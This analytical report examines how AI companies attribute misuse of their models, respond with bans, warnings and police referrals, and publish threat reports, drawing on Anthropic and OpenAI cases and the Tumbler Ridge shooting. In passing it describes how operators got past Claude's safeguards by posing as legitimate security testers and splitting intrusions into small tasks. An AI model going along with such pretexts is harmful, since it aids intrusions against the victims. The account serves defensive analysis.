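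The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. In 2019, the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, found that most agencies had adopted the three grades from the National Intelligence Council but disagreed on the criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The university also noted that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable. It makes little sense to call an invasion almost certain and then give that estimate low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

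Private firms have adapted the grades. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, by the security company Sophos, reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent, good reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means it is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources. Sophos warns that even its high-confidence judgements can be wrong. Other companies may define the grades differently, so the same grade in two threat reports may not reflect equally good evidence.

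A confidence grade is also hard to interpret unless readers know which claim it applies to. In GTG-14022, a Chinese operation to monitor dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only moderate confidence that the actor was a contractor for government clients. In GTG-14010, a Chinese operation to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria, it had low confidence that the operator was a contractor and not a state security body. That low grade applied to the type of employer, and Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without any such reservation.

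### The evidence and how it misleads

**Language.** A person's choice of words can help show where they come from. Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had written the Careto malware, which it exposed in 2014, partly because the code contained Spanish slang. Rid and Buchanan cite this case but caution that sophisticated attackers can fake such traces fairly easily. AI translation has made published text even less useful for attribution. The operator in the Syrian case spoke no Arabic, but Claude drafted his messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. He appeared fluent to his targets, but Anthropic could see that he was working in Chinese. An AI company therefore has better language evidence than the victims do, unless the operator also translates his instructions before entering them.

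**Working hours.** When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers switched off parts of their infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends. Rid and Buchanan report that this pattern matched business hours in Shanghai. But working hours alone can't identify a country, because Shanghai shares its time zone with Singapore and Perth, and Moscow shares its own with Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi. Operators can also work unusual hours to mislead anyone tracking them. Investigators have to separate the times when a person typed from the times when a program ran. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had thirteen AI agents collecting material on a schedule, and some of its work continued while the operators were away.

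**Infrastructure.** Attackers often reuse servers and domains to save money, which can connect operations that otherwise look separate. The connection's value depends on how the attackers obtained the server. Rid and Buchanan distinguish between hijacked, rented and owned computers. A rented server may lead to billing records and an owned one to a physical location, but a hijacked one can lead to an innocent person, like Karen in Lin's example.

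**Targets.** What an operator tries to steal can suggest whether he is a criminal after credit cards or a spy after diplomatic plans. The Syrian case offered more specific evidence. The operator looked for people whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic argued that he could use those relatives as leverage only with help from China's domestic security services. This is better evidence of a government link than a general interest in Uyghurs, though he might have collected the information in the hope that a government client would want it.

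An operation's targets mainly show who would benefit from it, and that can be several parties. Some of the Bangladeshi fake news also served India's interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that India directed it. Analysts can too easily fill gaps in the evidence with what they expect to find. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it.

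Users sometimes tell a model who they are. In a case involving files on religious leaders, Anthropic found a user who had described himself as an information security officer for the Chinese state. Such remarks are useful as evidence because users make them while trying to get work done, often without expecting an investigator to read them. But people also invent jobs and official permission to persuade a model to help. A role that a user gives the model is weaker evidence still. The actor in GTG-14022 told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, but a contractor, a student or a novelist could give the same instruction.

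A real tasking order uploaded by a user can be the best evidence in a case, but an uploaded document that mentions a government may also be a sales pitch or a forgery. Anthropic traced a Malaysian election manipulation platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company. The company had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help forge police and defence ministry documents from original design files. An investigator who found only the finished forgeries might have blamed the wrong government. Earlier drafts, the dates in a file and any instructions to change it can show whether the user received a document or fabricated it.

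Anthropic found text on Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched something Claude had written. Such a match is good evidence that a user's work reached a particular outlet. Investigators need to check that the model produced the text before the outlet published it, because users also paste published articles into a model to translate or edit them. A match also doesn't show whether the outlet employs the user, since newsrooms publish work by contractors and freelancers too.

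**Partners' intelligence.** Other investigators can supply what an AI company lacks, but the information a partner sends back may not be new. Anthropic found the operator in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, then wrote that their reporting had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Their reporting counts as a second source only to the extent that Anthropic had reached the same names from its own evidence. Anthropic's findings on S2T, a surveillance vendor, could be compared more clearly with earlier reporting. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure from leaked Colombian military files, and Anthropic later saw a user building a system with closely matching features.

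### Borrowed accounts, hired hands and planted clues

The registered owner of an account may have nothing to do with its misuse. Lin compares stolen credentials to a car that kills a pedestrian, where identifying the car's owner does not show who was driving. Attackers can steal API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, used only stolen keys to attack European political parties for a month. His software rotated between the keys so that his requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that this gives thieves cover as well as free computing, because their activity appears to come from the victim.

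Resellers cause a related error. If a spy, a student and a spammer all buy access through the same account, an investigator may combine the spy's targets, the student's university and the spammer's payment details into one actor who does not exist. Investigators can reduce this risk by separating the conversations by project, writing style and files before they look for an owner. They need to do the same when they accuse a rival company of distillation, since many customers' requests may have passed through one proxy. A reseller's customers may also be victims. Anthropic described a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it called Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

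Contractors make the last two rungs difficult even when investigators have identified the right person. A government can commission a particular operation, buy a general service, or receive unsolicited work from a firm that hopes for a contract. The operator's prompts could look much the same in all three situations. In GTG-14010, the operator also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government clients. This suggests that he worked for a vendor, but it does not show that anyone accepted the bids.

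Investigators also have to consider that someone may have planted the evidence. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that an attacker who poses as someone else may not expect to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. The attacker may only need to make the public doubt the attribution, so that a government has less support for a response. AI companies' reports make this easier to try because they show attackers that investigators read prompts. An attacker can easily add "the ministry wants this by Friday" to a prompt, but faking months of dull paperwork that fits real events and people is much more work. A long, consistent record therefore deserves more weight than one convenient remark.

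An attacker's skill used to be another clue to their identity. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, exploited four or five previously unknown software flaws and relied on detailed knowledge of the plant. Its makers probably also needed centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Rid and Buchanan concluded that few governments could have managed this. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was responsible. The methods of GTG-1002, the suspected state campaign it had exposed in November 2025, had spread to every class of actor it investigated. The hacktivist with the stolen keys apparently worked alone and broke into at least 14 organisations.

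Anthropic suggests that intent is now the main difference between state and non-state attackers. This is a fair conclusion about skill and labour, which models can now supply. It applies less to resources that models cannot supply, such as a set of Iranian centrifuges or a source inside a ministry. Investigators mostly have to infer intent from targets and documents, so mistakes about that evidence now do more damage.

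### A worked example

Suppose a company has traced some accounts to people in a certain country and wants to know whether the government directed them, or whether they acted on their own or for a private client. Based on similar past cases, the investigators start with odds of 1 to 4 for state direction, or 20 percent. For each clue, they estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the clue would appear if the state directed the work than if it didn't. They then multiply the odds by each ratio. All the numbers here are invented.

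| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the clue | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Language | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Working hours | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| Targets | 3 | 4.5 to 4 | 53% |
| Uploaded tasking document | 10 | 45 to 4 | 92% |

Language has a ratio of 1 because people from that country would speak it whether or not the government employed them. Office hours are slightly more typical of state employees, although private firms keep them too. The document makes the largest difference, raising the result on ODNI's scale from a "roughly even chance" to "very likely".

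Investigators can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent under each explanation. If the document is mainly a list of the people the accounts targeted, the targets add almost no further evidence, and counting both would count the same fact twice. Without the separate factor of 3 for the targets, the odds are 15 to 4, a probability of 79 percent. If the working hours also reflect only that a professional firm wrote the document, the odds fall to 10 to 4, or 71 percent.

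The document's ratio could also be wrong. A ratio of 10 might mean that such documents turn up in 30 percent of state-directed operations and 3 percent of others. If contractors often write mock orders to impress clients, the second figure might be 15 percent, which would lower the ratio to 2 and the combined probability from all the clues to 69 percent. An investigator who has not checked where the document came from should therefore lower its ratio. Reporting 92 percent "with low confidence" would leave the reader to guess how large the correction should be.

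The result also depends on the starting odds. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that state backing is likely under much narrower conditions than people usually assume. If the investigators started from odds of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 4, the same clues would give a probability of 83 percent with the document and 33 percent without it.

Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical routine can quantify attribution and that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight, so they would distrust such a calculation. Nobody has reliable ratios for most of these clues, so the 92 percent would be a poor number to publish. The calculation is still a useful internal check, because investigators have to say which clue supports their conclusion and how the conclusion would change if they were wrong about that clue.

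### Five cases compared

Four cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report rest on quite different kinds of evidence, and OpenAI's Burke Institute case adds a fifth.

The Iranian propaganda case, GTG-34001, has unusually good evidence about the organisations involved. Anthropic connected three accounts with the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (part of Iran's culture ministry), a regional Islamic Propaganda Office and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had hidden behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers because they could not reach Claude openly from Iran, but they repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in their conversations. Some of their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of people involved.

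These clues support one another because they come from different sources. A hoaxer could have typed a ministry's name, but would also have had to match real officials and produce plausible ministerial plans, including one for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Since these are state propaganda bodies, identifying them largely identifies the state. Anthropic wrote that each person worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which leaves open whether they were staff or contractors. The evidence also does not show how far up the government anyone approved the work.

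Anthropic traced GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake news sites, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites looked like independent newsrooms, but their operator had registered them from France within ten weeks and hosted them all in one shared setup. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspected that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that any government was in charge.

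That restraint was justified, because the evidence fits an agency with several clients better than an operation for one government. Anthropic counted 318 articles about Congo among at least 8,913, or under 4 percent, and the network rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. One of the clients could still have been a government. The articles on Congo usually supported its government's position, and many of the network's first followers on X had ties to the country.

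In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic learned a good deal about the operators but named no sponsor. They spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group examined foreign government networks and collected military documents in line with Chinese intelligence priorities. It also found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

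Anthropic also found that the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, which seems to weaken the case for a state programme. Their automated workflows carried out the foreign activity and seem to have done some real damage, since the group obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Students building a portfolio or looking for flaws to sell might behave like this, as might trainees or contractors practising on Chinese companies before moving on to foreign ones. More evidence of the students' technical skill wouldn't help to decide between these explanations, but payment records or messages from a client would.

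Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 to Russia depends partly on the work of other investigators. Anthropic had its own evidence, including a Russian-speaking operator who called himself "JackPoterz" and a long list of Ukrainian government and drone industry targets. It wrote that its attribution was "consistent with" public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had linked the activity to a group it calls Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, and that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

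The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware, a method that Microsoft described in July 2026. This fairly specific overlap with Microsoft's findings is more persuasive than a shared language, particularly for activity before July, when others could not yet have copied the method from Microsoft's report. But "consistent with" is a modest claim, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. A chain is also less certain than its links. If three independent links each had a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole chain would have a 73 percent chance. The case for Russian espionage is stronger than that figure suggests, since the targets support it directly, but the SVR's role depends much more on the chain.

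In the Burke Institute case, outsiders could check much of the evidence. OpenAI had found that most of the articles it sampled from the institute's website were copied from other people's work. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported further checks by the magazine Fortune. The website was registered in February 2025, but archived copies showed no publications before that October. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor listed as one of the institute's experts, told Fortune that she had no association with it. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. After OpenAI published its findings, the website replaced them with the name of a real author.

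This is strong evidence that the institute misled its readers, but much weaker evidence of a link to Russia. OpenAI also noticed the word "svetofor", which means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, in articles that seemed to be translations. The institute replied that other people's use of its name and publications did not prove any cooperation, coordination or funding. That is true in general, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the ChatGPT users had also written posts for accounts under the institute's own name and branding, which suggests a closer connection than an outsider quoting its work. To show who directed the institute, investigators would need evidence such as payments from Russia to its representatives in Israel, rather than more copied articles.

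## Acting on a finding: bans, warnings and reports to governments

A company can act before it knows who is behind an account. To close the account, it only needs evidence of misuse. To warn a victim, it needs the victim's name, which is often in the attacker's own files. A report to the police about planned violence is of little use unless it identifies a person. A report that blames a foreign government depends on the link between an operator and a state, which is usually the weakest part of the evidence. It makes sense to close accounts and warn victims first, and try to identify the sponsor later.

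### Ban at once or keep watching

An immediate ban stops the attacker from using the company's model, but it also alerts the attacker and cuts off new evidence. If the company keeps watching instead, it may find more accounts, servers and targets, but it knowingly continues to supply the tool.

Anthropic combined the two approaches against GTG-1002, a suspected state espionage campaign in 2025. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and contacted victims and authorities.

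Ten days can be too long to wait before acting. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals whom the company suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If an investigator had watched for a day and a half to learn more, the second theft would have been finished before they acted.

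Waiting to ban an account is easier to justify when the operation is slow and its targets are unknown. If Anthropic had banned GTG-20006, the group it links to Russian espionage, after the first phishing email, it might never have identified most of the group's targets. But an AI company has less need to wait than a security firm, because it may already hold weeks of the attacker's conversations, and closing the account does not erase them. A sensible rule is to stop live attacks at once and keep watching only while an operation is still being prepared.

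Bans also fail when a banned person opens another account. The company then loses track of someone it already had reason to worry about.

### Warning the victims

Victims can change passwords, shut out intruders and look for stolen data, but only if they know about the attack. They may also have evidence that the AI company lacks. A warning should therefore include indicators of compromise and a list of the accounts the attacker took over.

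The company has to choose carefully how it warns victims. GTG-20006 copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, so the attackers could have read a warning emailed to either firm. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice. A phone call to a verified number, or a visit from a national cybersecurity agency, would be safer.

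It can also be hard to decide who the victim is. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The provider can contact those customers more easily than Anthropic can, but it may want to delay telling them to protect its business. An AI company that warns only the provider should set a deadline for it to tell its customers, and then contact them itself.

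Dissidents and other private individuals are even harder to warn. A warning may frighten someone who can do little about it, or reach a phone that the surveillance operator controls. Human rights groups that already work with the person can often deliver the warning more safely, but the company then has to share sensitive information with them.

### Telling other AI companies

A banned attacker can move to another company's model within minutes. When companies share information, they make this harder, and they can also discover that two of them have each seen part of the same operation.

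The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres already serve banking, healthcare and other industries.

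These channels can also spread errors. If Anthropic had passed the names of all banned users to its competitors, people whose bans it later reversed might also have lost access to other companies' services, and a successful appeal to Anthropic would not have restored that access. Domains and malware fingerprints are safer to share than identities, because a recipient can check them against its own records before it acts.

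### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on electronic privacy, limits when a provider may voluntarily disclose users' content. A company has to answer three questions to apply it.

1. **Does the act cover the service?** It covers services that carry messages between users, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. A chatbot resembles the second kind. However, the act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. Many consumer terms let an AI company train models on chats, so these chats may fall outside the protection, while business contracts that forbid training have a better claim to it. The question is unsettled.
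2. **If it does, does an exception apply?** A provider may disclose content with the user's consent, or where necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may also give content to an American government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that the provider came across inadvertently, which fits poorly with a system built to search for abuse.
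3. **Is the information content at all?** Names, payment details and login records have weaker protection. A provider may give them to almost anyone except an American government body, which needs legal process or an exception.

On a strict reading, the act's emergency exception does not cover disclosures to the Canadian or British police, because the act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A company can send the information through the FBI instead, or argue that users consented to the disclosure when they accepted its terms.

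Companies behave as though the act applies to them. In its report on government requests, Anthropic cites the act's rule on preserving data and describes an emergency standard close to the act's. This is cautious because a company that wrongly assumes it is exempt could face lawsuits from users.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more permissive. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government even when other laws would otherwise prohibit it, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims if they follow its rules. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The act generally prevents agencies from using the shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities.

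Much of what AI companies find falls outside this law. It covers malware and attack servers, but usually not propaganda campaigns, because they don't threaten a computer system. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, such as evading a regional ban.

The act lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Before relying on its protections, a company now has to confirm that a later extension covers the date on which it shares. Without one, the company can still share many indicators, but it takes on more legal risk.

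### When a company becomes an arm of the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. It generally does not apply when a company searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether a company did so, courts look mainly at whether officials encouraged or knew of the search, and whether the company was trying to help them or had its own purpose.

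A company may keep an account open instead of banning it, to understand an attack on its service. If the FBI asks it to leave the account open and look for particular evidence, a court may treat the search as the government's own, which usually requires a warrant. The company's investigators should therefore record their own reasons for continuing, and ask the police for legal process if the police want more information.

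Human review also affects whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California held that police needed one to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known child abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have allowed similar searches without a warrant. An AI company avoids the problem by having a person read the relevant conversation first and sending only what that person has read.

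American law on child sexual abuse material shows how legislators can require reports without turning companies into police agents. Providers must report apparent instances that they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but they do not have to search for them.

### The European approach

American law mostly sets out when a company may share information, while the European Union's Digital Services Act sometimes requires it to. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. This duty covers crimes that have already happened and crimes that are likely to happen, even if they are not imminent.

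Under Article 18, the service must inform the authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't identify that state, it must inform either Europol or the authorities of the state where it is established or has its legal representative. However, the duty applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and it is debatable how far a private chat with a model fits that description. Anthropic publishes reports under the act only for the Claude features it considers covered.

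Outside this duty, a company may be able to rely on "legitimate interests" to disclose personal data, as it can to detect misuse. It must still limit what it sends, and it may need further grounds to send the data abroad. The Digital Services Act also forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or transmit.

### Which government to tell

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It did not name the authorities it told in each case. The choice of authorities matters because an operation often involves several countries.

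The victim's government can usually do the most to help, and the government of the country where the operator lives can arrest him. The company's home government is the easiest to reach and may have the best intelligence. American and British companies can report attacks to the FBI or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI and Anthropic also work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but these bodies mainly test models and do not investigate crimes.

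A government may be a poor recipient for a report if it has ties to those behind the campaign. In the Malaysian election case, the vendor had sought a contract with the communications regulator, so a warning to that regulator might have reached a prospective client. If an American company reports a campaign tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the US government may not want to act, because the Emirates are a US partner. A company can reduce these risks by deciding in advance which agencies it trusts with which kinds of case, and by asking whether the recipient could use the information against the people it is meant to protect.

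### What governments ask for

Governments can also demand information. OpenAI's policy on these requests allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The table shows how many requests the two companies received, excluding national security orders. Account requests are for names, payment details and similar records, and content requests are for prompts, responses or files.

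| | Account requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests to the company grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, which suggests that police now treat chats as an ordinary source of evidence. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and for 7 of its 20 other requests.

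US law allows companies to report national security orders only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024, so these figures don't show whether either company received any.

Reports about child abuse are far more common than any of these requests. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the national centre in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Neither company's figures on government requests include the tips it volunteered about spies, hackers or people who seemed likely to commit violence. The companies have more discretion over these tips than over any other part of the system, and the public cannot tell how many they sent.

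Users also have less protection when a company volunteers information about them to a government than when the government requests it. Anthropic promises to tell users about government requests for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The promise does not cover reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

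In June 2025 she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations, and staff reviewed them. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it. The company's test was whether there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It contacted the police only after the shooting.

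Outsiders still cannot judge how clear the warning was, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, families allege that the account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). In September, the magazine Mother Jones printed what it presented as the shooter's chats. It did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

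OpenAI's clearest account is a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. O'Leary admitted that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. O'Leary also admitted that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under its newer criteria.

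O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise those criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. In the letter, she did not mention any effort to apply the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Reviewing those accounts would be an obvious step whenever a company lowers its threshold, at least for the most serious cases, if it still has the records.

OpenAI mainly changed the evidence it required. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", but reviewers no longer need to see the target, means and timing of an attack in the conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

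These are improvements, but the word "imminent" remains a problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 who read the word literally could have correctly concluded that no attack was imminent and still missed a future killer. OpenAI now says it would refer the account, which implies it reads the word more loosely. A test based on how serious and credible a threat is, with urgency determining only how fast to act, would describe that practice more accurately.

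Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Israel National News reported that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report of detailed violent scenarios might have meant more to officers who knew this history than to OpenAI staff who did not, though one could argue that the police already knew enough and another warning would have changed little. This difference in knowledge is a good reason to let the police combine the evidence once a company has found something serious.

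### What changed in Canadian law

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill would require chatbot operators above a certain size or level of risk to describe the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police. They would also have to tell a new regulator how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version of these reports would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation.

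These provisions would make companies' reporting of violent users visible, which would fill the largest gap in the current transparency reports. They would not require a company to report such a user, or even to have criteria for doing so. The bill does not specifically require operators to count how many referrals led to an arrest, a medical intervention or nothing. Without those figures, the regulator would struggle to judge whether a reporting threshold was any good. According to GALA, the regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police.

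Another provision would require the chatbot to end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Penalties for breaches could reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for offences, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains.

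The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable.

### How readily companies should call the police

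Supporters of wider reporting argue that the companies can see warnings that nobody else can. One supporter told 620 CKRM that the police are "currently blind to" conversations that could help prevent tragedies. This argument is strongest when a user describes a specific victim or has access to weapons, because the harm could be irreversible and a police check is a small burden by comparison.

The case for referring users to the police weakens as the threshold for referral falls. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 users a year who write about violence in a worrying way, and two of them will go on to attack someone. If the company refers them all, the police will investigate 998 people who would have hurt nobody. If each referral of a real attacker has a one in four chance of stopping the attack, the policy prevents one attack every two years on average. These numbers are invented, but a company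 that wants to lower its threshold should be able to estimate the real ones.

A police visit can do harm. Officers may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or of a novelist whose fiction was mistaken for a threat. People who fear this may stop talking about violent thoughts to a system that could have directed them to help. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might refer threatening users to the police, and Al-Sibai, writing in the magazine Futurism, described an angry response. Six months later, the public was angry that the company had not made such a referral.

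The civil liberties objection is strongest against a legal duty to monitor conversations. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a chatbot cannot interrupt every violent conversation unless its operator monitors all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations, so the immediate change for their users might be small. But a legal duty would prevent a company from offering a more private service, and the data would already be there if a later government wanted companies to look for other subjects too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which supports regulating chatbots, also warns that mandatory monitoring and reporting would raise serious concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

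Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press in *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". She thought a legal minimum should be narrow and would probably differ little from OpenAI's stated policy. A narrow duty to report credible threats that a human reviewer has already confirmed seems the best compromise. Companies could no longer stay silent about a danger they had recognised, but they would not have to search for others.

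When a user is desperate but has threatened nobody, a relative may be more useful than a police officer, unless the relative is the source of the danger. OpenAI can notify the parents of teenagers who show signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact.

### When the government has other business with the company

OpenAI now deals with Canadian authorities in several roles. It sends tips to the police and has promised to work with the federal government on its referral criteria. Federal ministers are also promoting a bill that would regulate the company. British Columbia is suing it in California (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI in California Court*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and the company has asked a court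 to review the order (CityNews, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

A company can reasonably help the police and still contest a regulator's order, since a court can decide whether the order is lawful. The greater danger is that these pressures all favor reporting. Thirty more complaints over the shooting, filed in federal court in San Francisco in September, accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. A company that fails to report a user who goes on to kill faces lawsuits and public anger, whereas someone it reports needlessly may never learn why the police came. Without an outside check, the company protects itself best by reporting too much.

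The US government is also a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic each won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government can also influence product launches. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted a new model to a small group of partners in June 2026 at the government's request.

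None of this shows that either company has changed a finding to please Washington. But it does mean that officials who receive a company's intelligence may also be able to reward or punish it, so the company could find it easier to report Iranian propagandists than an American contractor. To guard against this, a company can keep the staff who negotiate with governments out of decisions about referrals, apply the same written criteria to allies and adversaries, and insist on legal process when officials want more than it chose to send. It could also publish the number of tips it volunteers to each country, which would show whether they go mostly to the governments it most needs to please.

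## Publishing the finding: what threat reports show and leave out

When a company passes a finding to an agency or another AI company, the recipient can ask for more evidence, but readers of a public threat report have to judge the finding by what the company publishes. Attackers also read the report and learn how the company caught them, so details that make an accusation more credible may hinder the next investigation.

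### The GTG-1002 report

The most disputed example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The framework broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences.

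The argument that followed often ran together three separate questions. Anthropic printed a different amount of evidence on each.

| Question | Anthropic's claim | Evidence in the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacks happen? | The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful | An account of six phases and the types of organisation targeted, but no names |
| How much did the AI do? | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | The speed, volume and pattern of requests, and two timed examples |
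| Who ordered them? | A Chinese state-sponsored group | No stated basis |

Anthropic also claimed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. That phrase, which the technology news site The Stack quoted, comes from a shorter announcement and does not appear in the full report.

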